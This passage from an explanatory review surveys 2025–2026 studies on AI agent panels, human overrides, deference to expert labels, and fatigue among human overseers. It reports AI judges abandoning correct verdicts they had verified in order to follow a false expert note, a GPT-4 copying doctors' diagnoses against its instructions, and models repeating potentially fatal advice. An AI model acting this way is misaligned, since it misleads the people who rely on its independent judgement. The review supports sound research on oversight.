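The percentages compare totals, so they don't mean that a second look caused 79.6% of the agreement and labels caused another 12%. Two similar totals can also include different programs. For example, 18 programs were unanimous only when the judges saw reasons, and six were unanimous only when they did not. Adding reasons makes the prompt longer as well as more informative, and the comparison doesn't separate those effects. Shu also cut each judge's reasoning at 400 characters, which may have removed the more persuasive parts, so arguments might matter more in a discussion that gave them more room.

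The random verdicts affected which way the judges changed their answers. In that version, 89.5% of changes went towards the majority shown, although it carried no information about the program. That figure probably overstates the majority's influence. Shu drew each random verdict as "correct" with a probability of 82%, to match the real verdicts, so a judge shown six of them saw a majority for "correct" about 92% of the time and a majority for "incorrect" about 1% of the time. A general drift towards "correct" on second reading would therefore produce a similar figure. The agreement rates are better evidence that labels matter, because real verdicts produced more agreement than a second look alone, while random ones produced less.

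GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing real peers, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The ranking of the seven judges was almost the same with random peers. Shu suggests using made-up peers to screen models for the tendency to change verdicts after seeing others'. But Hao and colleagues' results imply that a model that often changes its answer when reconsidering alone would also score badly.

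A second look also doesn't always remove disagreement. In Batra and colleagues' tests, twelve rounds of debate made almost every divided group unanimous, but twelve rounds of reconsidering alone did so for only about 36%. When the first majority was wrong, debate ended with all three agents on that same wrong answer 76% of the time in two of the models, compared with 54% and 43% when the agents reconsidered alone. Part of the difference from Shu's results may be due to the number of options. Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, so a lone dissenter that changed its mind made the panel unanimous, whereas many of Batra and colleagues' questions offered more options. Shu's advice to check before any second look, even a solitary one, is sound for panels that behave like Shu's, but solitary reconsideration may remove much less of the disagreement in other panels.

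### Finding the decisions to override

A person with the power to override a panel can reverse a 7–0 vote as easily as a 4–3 vote, but has no way to tell which decisions need reversing. After Shu's last discussion round, 289 of the 291 votes were unanimous, and 22 of those were wrong. A reviewer who opened unanimous cases at random would have found one error in about 13 cases, and would have had to recognise it even though all seven judges agreed on the wrong answer. Some agents may still carry traces of their first view internally, but the vote count no longer shows them.

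The gain in accuracy from overriding a panel is the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of cases. Shu tried two simple policies. The first let test results overrule the panel only on close votes. Before the discussion, it corrected the panel on two programs and made no mistakes, a gain of 0.69 points. After the discussion, it never applied. The second policy let the tests overrule any vote. After the discussion, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, which on 291 programs means one right override and two wrong ones.

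A program that fails one of the sampled tests also fails the full set, so a failure is always a good reason to reject it, but a faulty program can still pass the sample. Both wrong overrides must have accepted such programs after the panel had rightly rejected them. The tests contradicted the panel on only one of its 22 remaining errors, so this check could have corrected only that one even with unlimited power to override. A person who understands the code might catch more, or might be misled by the same plausible-looking code as the judges. Shu's results don't show which, because no person took part.

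Checking close votes first and holding the discussion each corrected two errors, so either one left 22 errors on the 291 programs. After the early check, 14 of those errors would still have come with a split vote, compared with none after the discussion, so a second reviewer would have had slightly more to work with.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied overrides on a larger scale. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions from six standard test sets, first blind and then in two discussion rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of them. The researchers then compared ways of deciding when to side with the dissenter.

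| Who decides | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the whole discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| A trained gate | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| A perfect reviewer | 175 | 0 | +9.98 points |

The gate from He and colleagues is a small statistical model trained on earlier discussions with known answers. It estimates the probability that the dissenter is right from 22 features of a discussion, including how much support each side's reasoning received, whether the dissenter held its position and whether it brought in new arguments. It overturns the majority only when that probability passes a high threshold. GPT-4o, which had no training for this task, found more of the dissenters that were right than the gate did, but 57% of its overrides were wrong, so the panel would have done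 better without it. He and colleagues think that GPT-4o shared the debating models' blind spots.

Eight of the features are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning. Without them, the gate still made 32 correct overrides and seven wrong ones, so most of its success came from simpler records of who agreed with whom and who changed sides. A person reviewing after the discussion could use the same records if the system kept them.

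The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat too high. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six test sets using the same predictions they used to measure the gain, and one threshold for all six gave 1.08 points. Success also varied by subject, with all 11 overrides right on school mathematics but seven of the nine mistakes on a set of science and technology questions. The gate avoided harm largely because it left most splits unchanged, and it recovered only 22% of the dissenters who were right.

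In contrast to Shu's judges, these agents still disagreed on 39.1% of questions after two discussion rounds. One reason may be that He and colleagues told them not to change an answer just because others disagreed, and assigned one of them to be an auditor who resists groupthink. How much disagreement remains for a late reviewer therefore depends partly on how the designers set up the discussion. This matters for the gate because it acts only when the vote is split. Even a perfect version would have left 15.7% of the answers wrong.

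### Better evidence than another opinion

GPT-4o's failure as an arbiter raises the question of what a reviewer should bring to a case. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared several kinds of outside evidence on 150 competition mathematics problems. Their panel was one model answering each problem 16 times, with no discussion. Eight further attempts could then overrule the majority if enough of them produced the same alternative answer. Ma and Zhang repeated this with three models.

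More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything, and it changed nothing when at least seven of the eight new attempts had to agree. It was more useful to have the model write programs and a computer run them. When five of eight results had to match, the programs corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and spoiled 0.67. When six had to match, they corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. Ma and Zhang caution that a program can run without solving the right problem, and that they did not show that running the code caused the improvement.

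They also let one model overrule another. A more accurate second model corrected more answers than it spoiled, while a less accurate one did the reverse at the two looser settings. Combining a weak model with a stronger one never clearly beat using the stronger one alone. Likewise, if a human expert is better than the panel, combining the two may not beat using the expert alone, and the argument for keeping the panel is that it saves the expert's time.

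A reviewer who only chooses between the panel's answers also can't correct a case in which all of them are wrong. When the majority in Ma and Zhang's experiment was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 attempts in only 43% of cases. The rest required a new answer. This problem does not arise when the verdict is simply "safe" or "unsafe", but it does when the agents must find the bug or write the repair.

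When a minority of agents has the right answer, examining the exact point of disagreement seems to work better than rereading everything. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and compares the evidence where the branches separate. When a right minority had lost the vote, the system recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. When the majority was already right, it kept the right answer in 97% and 92% of cases, respectively. On the competition problems, it therefore gains more right answers than it loses if outvoted right answers are more than about a tenth as common as right majorities.

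A late reviewer can use the agents' stated probabilities, as well as their votes, to find errors. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate and asked each one for the probability of every possible answer. After the last round, a rule based on those probabilities flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Because right answers were far more common, about 70% of the flagged cases would have needed no correction.

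### The corrections that discussion makes

One response to Shu's results would be to cancel the discussion and review the blind vote, which would preserve the disagreement but lose every correction the agents would have made. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied debates between three copies of the same model on multiple-choice questions. They counted collapses, in which a right majority turned wrong, and corrections, in which a wrong majority turned right.

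Accuracy may barely change even when discussion causes both collapses and corrections. In one set of 200 debates, discussion spoiled six right majorities and corrected five wrong ones, so accuracy fell only from 76% to 75.5%. In a larger set of 6,525 debates, always returning to the blind vote would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.48 percentage points. Based on those counts, always returning to the blind vote would make sense only to someone who considers a collapse at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

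Most of those debates used small models that often started out wrong, so there were many errors for discussion to correct. Li and colleagues also settled three-way ties in the blind vote alphabetically, so some of the corrections may be cases where the blind panel had no majority. Shu's judges were right far more often at the start, and discussion barely improved their accuracy. Together, the results suggest that cancelling the discussion loses little accuracy when the blind vote is already good.

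Li and colleagues tried a narrower rule on a separate set of 1,255 debates, restoring the blind majority only when the first discussion round had changed it. Because such a change can make the answer better or worse, the rule prevented 74 collapses but also lost 56 corrections. All of the benefit came from four groups of debates with many collapses. In the other groups, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

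A person could examine those changes one by one instead of applying a fixed rule. The majority switched between right and wrong in about one in six of the 6,525 debates, so a reviewer who had both the blind and the final votes could skip most cases. This would miss errors that persisted through the discussion, including most of the unanimous errors in Shu's experiment.

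## What happens when agents see a human expert's answer first

A reviewer who gives a verdict before the blind round does not have to check a unanimous vote for errors later, but the agents may just repeat the verdict. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) measured how often AI models follow an answer labelled as an expert's. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on three sets of 300 yes/no questions about reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement, and required one-word answers.

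In the first experiment, a sentence after each question stated that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other AI models had all given the same answer. These sources were only labels in the prompt, with no real experts involved. Bajaj and Tiganj gave that answer a one-half probability of being right, so no source was more reliable than another.

| Questions | Wrong with no outside answer (range over the four models) | Followed nine wrong models | Followed nine wrong experts |
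|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Because the questions have only two options, the last two columns include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. On the reading questions, seeing wrong answers from nine models raised the error rate by about five points, while seeing them from nine experts raised it by about 25. The moral questions are harder to interpret, because the models differed widely before they saw any outside answer and "right" there means matching the test set's moral label. The influence of friends was within two points of that of other AI models, so a human source had extra influence only if the prompt called it an expert.

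### One expert against one model

The second experiment is closer to the case of a single reviewer. The models read that a domain expert had given one answer and an AI model had given the opposite. They changed their original answers in only 7.1% of cases on the reading and reasoning questions and 12.7% on the moral ones. When they did change, they switched to the expert's answer 91.2% of the time on reading questions, 94.7% on reasoning questions and 81.3% on moral questions. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were to the AI model's answer.

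The rates of change are low partly because the expert contradicted the model's original answer in only half of the cases. Each question appeared twice, once with the expert supporting each answer. When the expert disagreed with them, the models switched to the expert's answer about 13% of the time on reading and reasoning questions and 21% on moral ones.

The claim that a human verdict overrides the agents' judgement is therefore weaker for one reviewer than for nine unanimous experts. Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far wrong answers shifted Llama's log-odds between "yes" and "no" on the reading questions. Nine wrong experts shifted them by 7.97 on average, and one wrong expert opposed by a model shifted them by 2.98. If a model started out 99% sure of the right answer, the larger shift would reduce its confidence to about 3%, and the smaller one to about 83%. Part of the difference may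 come from the opposing model, though. A reviewer who writes to the agents before the blind round usually meets no opposition, so could have more influence than the lone expert did.

### A vote of seven

The reading figures can show what wrong experts might do to a panel. Suppose seven agents vote on questions where the outside answer is wrong. If each agent is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

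P = Σ C(7, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, summed over j = 4, 5, 6, 7,

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of seven. Agents that follow nine wrong models 16% of the time are right 84% of the time, which gives a majority that is right in about 98% of cases. Agents that follow nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time are right 63.5% of the time, and their majority is right in about 77%.

This calculation assumes that all the agents are equally accurate, that every question is equally hard and that nobody discusses the answers. It also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is unlikely when all seven have read the same sentence about the same experts. If the agents were instead always right or wrong together, the panel would be only as accurate as one agent, and its accuracy would fall from 84% to 63.5% when the experts are wrong. In either case, wrong experts lower the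 panel's accuracy by about 21 points, but only on the questions they get wrong. If they get one question in ten wrong, the overall loss is about two points, before counting any gain on the other nine.

### Rank, record and persistence

How much a wrong answer misleads a model can depend on the stated rank of the person who favours it. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on four sets of exam questions, comparing four ranks each in medicine, law and mathematics. They added one line to each question, naming a person's rank and the answer that person favoured. Without this hint, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right on 54.3% of one set of medical questions. Wrong hints lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when they came from a first-year medical student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from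 a board-certified physician.

The model also became more confident after the physician's wrong hints, so a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a person could miss many of these errors. Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options, so the model wrote no reasoning that might have exposed the bad hint. The effect may be smaller for agents that work through a case first.

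In Batra and colleagues' tests, a stated track record influenced agents more than a title did. A label that gives a reviewer's past accuracy on similar cases may therefore influence agents more than a job title would.

Agents can also defer to rank when they already have the correct answer. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second agent proposed the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and proposed a wrong one. An auditor and a summariser then decided the final plan. In ten runs where nothing drew attention to the clinician's experience, the final plan was right every time. In another ten, the last two agents' instructions stressed that experience but also warned that authorities can be wrong, and every run ended with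 the clinician's plan. The clinician was an agent rather than a human, and the agents did not vote. The auditor was also limited to checking matters such as allergies and dosing errors, so a panel free to examine the whole case might be less easily swayed.

An authority's influence in a conversation comes partly from holding its position. In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two agents spent twelve turns deciding which of two texts was better. One agent represented the general public and the other had a title such as judge, mentor or expert. With DeepSeek R1 in both roles, the public agent agreed with the expert's opening choice on 91.7% of one set of texts at the start and on all of them by the fourth turn. With GPT-4o, agreement rose from 50% to 63.3%. *Belief in Authority* attributes the effect mainly to titled agents holding their position while the untitled agent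 gave way. When GPT-4o in a titled role rated the two texts as equal, the other agent did not move towards that view. The texts had no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence but not error.

### When deference helps

Following an expert is useful if the expert is usually right. Correct hints from the physician raised the small DeepSeek model's accuracy by 38.1 points. If the physician is right in a share r of cases, the expected change in accuracy is

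38.1r − 35.6(1 − r),

which is positive once r exceeds about 48%. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would be right about 85% of the time. That is far better than its own 54%, but worse than the physician alone. The hint improves the model, yet consulting such a model after the physician has decided would lower accuracy. An early verdict makes more sense when the agents can catch some of the reviewer's mistakes.

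Stronger models benefit as well. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Some versions differed only in how long the model reasoned. Each version listed possible diagnoses, first alone and then after reading a clinician's notes. Expert notes raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Notes from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis lowered that share by only 5.4 points.

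These two figures do not fairly compare benefit with harm. A model could gain from the expert notes simply by copying the right diagnosis. The misleading notes left that diagnosis out, but a model could still add it to its own list. Models also copied dangerous advice. Of the recommended next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of 20 runs.

When Lopez and colleagues applied a majority vote, keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The vote also removed about a fifth of the experts' helpful steps. Runs that read the same bad advice therefore do not always make the same error, and a panel's vote can still offer some protection.

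Real clinicians can influence an AI's answer without meaning to. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI answered first in one group, while doctors in the other worked alone and then gave the AI their answers with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view.

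The researchers noticed signs in the transcripts that the AI was not listing its diagnoses independently, as it was supposed to, so they checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. This analysis was unplanned and the sample was small, but it used doctors' actual answers rather than invented labels.

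The loss of independence had no clear effect on the doctors' overall results. Their final answers scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. The order also changed what the doctors read before they answered, so the trial does not show how much of that gap came from the AI's copying.

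### A verdict or something to check

A reviewer can contribute early without stating a verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) compared telling an AI judge in a note that there is a fault with asking it to look for that fault. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether another agent had completed its task. Such judges should be hard to mislead because they can gather their own evidence.

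The researchers first tested how easily a false note could change a correct verdict. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it met, or did not meet, the requirements. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the work because of the supposed expert's opinion. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models among the judges, the model likewise found the right answer and then deferred to the note. Even when the note's writer admitted to having only skimmed the work, the note reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

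Brown and colleagues then varied the wording of a note shown to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to mark the types of fault present in failed work. It marked far more faults when told that a fault was present than when asked to check for one. The statement had the most effect when attributed to an expert and the least when attributed to another AI judge. Using "definitely" had more effect than using "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

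In the shop's patch example, asking agents to "check whether a password change ends every open session" should therefore leave them more independent than telling them "this patch is unsafe". The experiment does not show that such requests help agents find more real faults, because the researchers had no answer key for the types of fault and could measure only how far the judge's markings shifted. They also did not test new evidence, such as the output of a failed test. But their judges often had decisive evidence and still followed the false verdict, which is a reason to give agents evidence instead of a verdict, rather than both.

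Giving reasons for a verdict is not a reliable safeguard, because reasons can make an agent more critical or more compliant, depending on the model. In another test, Lopez and colleagues took cases where a model had chosen the right diagnosis and had a clinician suggest a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 switched in 16.5% of cases when the clinician only named the diagnosis and in 45.7% when the clinician added supporting reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when given reasons, in 42.9% of cases compared with 73.9% without them.

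Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident worked more consistently. Misleading notes lowered the share of GPT-5's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement closed this gap, and GPT-5 still benefited from expert notes. The statement also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

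For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own diagnosis before showing it the clinician's. In a panel, that means withholding the reviewer's verdict until after the blind round. The drawback is that some models then rarely accept a correction. When GPT-5's reasoning setting went from none to high, it kept more of its right diagnoses against a wrong argument (93.8%, up from 54.3%) but gave up far fewer of its wrong ones for a right argument (26.3%, down from 86.4%).

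## How a unanimous AI panel affects the person who reviews last

The agents' verdict can sway a reviewer who waits until they have voted, although waiting does keep the reviewer from influencing the vote. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured this effect on reviewers with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

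The AIs were decision trees, which are simple statistical models, and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). They made their predictions separately, and GPT-4o turned each prediction into a short written explanation. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average, so each AI was slightly more accurate than a typical participant.

### Why the person answers twice

Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The judge commits to an answer, reads the advice and then gives a final answer. Recording the first answer lets researchers see whether the advice changed the judge's mind. On the income task, participants with one AI agreed with it in 86% of their final answers, but many had given the same answer before reading the advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched 54% of the time.

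Comparing the two answers also separates helpful influence, where a person gives up a wrong answer for right advice, from harmful influence, where a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice. However, people may change their minds on a second look even without advice, as AI agents often do, and Tsuchiya and Baba had no comparison group that reconsidered alone.

Three AIs helped somewhat more than one on two tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. On the dating task, the median participant with three AIs still did worse than any of those AIs would have done alone.

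### Full agreement, one dissent and a close split

The table shows how often participants who had three AIs switched to the majority's answer when their own first answer differed from it.

| Task | Panel's vote | Switched when the panel was right | Switched when the panel was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
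| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

Participants switched at similar rates in both cases, whereas someone who could tell good advice from bad would have switched often in the first and seldom in the second. When a unanimous panel disagreed with them about reoffending or dating, they were slightly more likely to follow its advice if it was wrong than if it was right. These small gaps mean little, because participants varied widely and some saw few cases in which a unanimous panel was wrong. But there is no sign that people recognised a unanimous panel's mistakes.

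When one AI dissented, the rate at which people switched to a wrong answer fell by 33 to 39 percentage points, depending on the task, but the rate at which they switched to a right answer also fell, by 22 to 44 points. Dissent therefore made people more likely to keep their first answers, whether or not those were right.

Tsuchiya and Baba used five AIs, so they could also compare panels with a single dissenter to panels that were closely split. They measured how often participants gave up their own answer for the majority's.

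| Task | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

With five AIs, a lone dissent significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. The evidence that it protected right answers is weaker than with three AIs, since none of the differences between 5–0 and 4–1 votes was significant on that measure. After a 4–1 vote, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. After a 3–2 vote they were not, and participants became less confident on two tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba think close splits confused people, which may explain why five AIs did not help more than three.

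The researchers did not control which cases produced agreement. The AIs probably agreed more on easy cases, so some of the difference between a unanimous vote and a split may come from how easy the cases were.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible in this experiment, because the AIs had answered separately and were more accurate when they all agreed. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". There is much less reason to follow a unanimous panel when the AIs have discussed their answers with each other. In Shu's experiment, discussion made almost every vote unanimous, whether the answer was right or wrong. People who kept the habit of trusting agreement would trust such a panel too much.

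Reviewers may also not notice the panel's influence. Participants with three or five AIs rated the pressure they felt at an average of only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. When three AIs agreed, participants' confidence in their answers rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of the same length. A rule that calls in a second reviewer when the first feels unsure could therefore miss many cases in which a unanimous panel has misled the first. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not change participants' accuracy or how often they switched answers.

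### What a first answer protects

Participants in the experiment all answered before reading the advice, but they still gave up between 58% and 79% of their right answers when three AIs agreed on a wrong one. Answering first is therefore not enough to keep a reviewer independent. It may still weaken the panel's influence, but the experiment couldn't test this because no group saw the advice first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors gained no clear advantage from answering first, though the order also affected the AI's answers.

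The potential loss is large. Suppose a panel makes 100 unanimous errors, and a reviewer working alone would spot 60 of them. If the reviewer then gave up correct answers as often as these participants did, they would keep only 13 to 25 of those 60 corrections.

If the system keeps the reviewer's first answer, a team can see where the reviewer disagreed with the panel and then gave in, and can send those cases to a second person. Using only first answers would waste good advice, since participants with three AIs usually became more accurate after reading it. Comparing the first and final answers keeps that benefit, but it adds work on cases where the reviewer was simply wrong at first.

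### Experts and a figure already on the screen

Crowdsourced participants have little expertise in predicting incomes or crimes, so they had good reason to rely on advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the judgements in each round had a ten-second countdown.

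The researchers were looking for anchoring, a pull towards a figure already seen. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, then w is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it in full. Rearranging the formula makes the final estimate a weighted average, F = (1 − w)I + wA.

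Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to all 560 AI-assisted judgements. The experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the experts' fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance on the AI, which also runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

The 0.44 figure probably overstates the AI's influence. No group estimated twice without the AI, and a second, independent estimate would also resemble the AI's to some extent, because both depend on what is in the image. A weight near one half is also not a mistake in itself if the AI's advice is about as good as the expert's own estimate. With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

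The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but following it did harm in decisions that depend on a threshold. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test. In 67 of the 560 judgements, the expert followed the AI across the threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected an error, and 38 (about 7% of all judgements) replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

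These harmful changes were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The experiment tested a single AI, not a panel, but it suggests that expertise reduces the influence of advice without removing it, and that a hurried final reviewer makes larger errors when the advice misleads them.

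### Checking less as trust grows

These experiments treat each judgement separately, while a reviewer in a company may see dozens of verdicts in a row. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people from one industrial research lab repaired faulty plans for a team of agents. Each person did eight tasks in two sessions, and the whole study took 70 to 171 minutes per person. At first, participants carefully checked the results of intermediate steps. Later they accepted results that merely looked plausible, while their trust in the AI-assisted editing tools grew.

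Participants were already cautious about AI before the study, rating their habit of verifying its output at 5.3 out of 7 on average and their trust in it at only 3.6. He and colleagues blame fatigue for the decline, but growing trust could have had the same effect, and some participants may have learned which checks they could safely skip. The researchers based the finding on observation and comments and reported no rate of decline. More convenient editing tools did not produce better work. Participants reached the right final answer in 63.5% of tasks with the full set of tools and in 71.2% with a basic version. The researchers concluded that such tools shift a person's effort from writing a plan to checking it, which tired participants neglected.

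A person who reviews a panel's unanimous verdicts last faces the same problem, with less to keep them alert. If most of those verdicts are right, as they were in Shu's experiment, most careful checks will find no errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can read and keep asking for permission to continue, so people start approving requests without much thought. Because the agents do the work, people also get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more capable a system is, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

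When training agents, developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make later reviews even weaker.

This is a position paper, and the training loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, saying that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it does not show how fast skills decline. The planning study supports the claim about tired reviewers but has no bearing on skills lost over months or years.

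Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation to reduce fatigue, and regular work without AI to keep skills in use. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, though Tsuchiya and Baba's evidence suggests this would be useful mainly as a record. Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agents' output and count how many the reviewer catches. For a panel, a team could mix in faulty patches marked as unanimously approved. This would directly measure whether the reviewer can still resist a unanimous verdict, but it would take up some of the reviewer's time with invented cases.

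### Reading both sides of an argument

Someone who reviews early may have only a few lines of reasons to read. The best reason to review late is that the person can read the complete arguments, including the reply to each objection, and judge which side has the stronger case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this in five experiments with 507 participants.

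The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and images of black holes. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, 92 of them then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants then chose again.

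Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen participants changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed from the right one to the wrong one. In a comparison group of 80 people, a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

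The benefit of debate may be smaller than these figures suggest. The debate group started ten points lower than the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The participants were also not experts in the subjects, so the result may not apply to a programmer who reviews code. But nearly five times as many people changed to the correct answer as changed away from it, even though one debater always argued for a false answer.

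A unanimous panel gives the reviewer something closer to the one-sided conversation. If agent C has dropped its objection to the patch, the final messages contain three arguments for merging and none against. The case for late review therefore depends on whether the system preserves the disagreement. It can show the reviewer the dissent from the blind round, or assign one agent to argue against the verdict regardless of what the agents have agreed. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that hearing a false case alongside the true one only slightly reduces the number of right answers. The researchers did not test what happens when the reviewer also knows that the whole panel has voted for one side.

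The title's contrast between people and weaker AI models is about improvement, not final accuracy. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both are older models, but they answered most questions correctly before the debates and were still much more accurate than the human participants afterward. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Replacing the human who reviews last with another model is therefore risky if that model is easily confused, though a well-informed model may be more accurate than a person who has just learned the subject from a debate.

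Using several human reviewers appeared to help more than extending the discussion. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their separate answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. In another experiment, people who had read a debate discussed it with one another for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

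## Why a late correction can overshoot

A reviewer's comment takes time to write, and agents that keep working in the meantime may have changed their answer before it arrives. Suppose three agents are estimating how long a shop's login page will be offline while the team installs a patch. They say 60 minutes, but the true figure is 50, so a reviewer tells them to subtract 10. If they have already lowered their estimate to 50 when the comment arrives, following it takes them to 40. When late corrections like this arrive every round, the estimate can swing above and below the true figure, and the swings can grow.

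Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, worked out when the swings die away and when they grow. The checker in the model is an agent with access to evidence, but the same mathematics applies to anyone who corrects late in this way.

### One error and one delay

In its simplest form, the model is

next error = a × current error − β × the error δ rounds ago.

- The error is the agents' estimate minus the truth, so it is negative when the estimate is too low.
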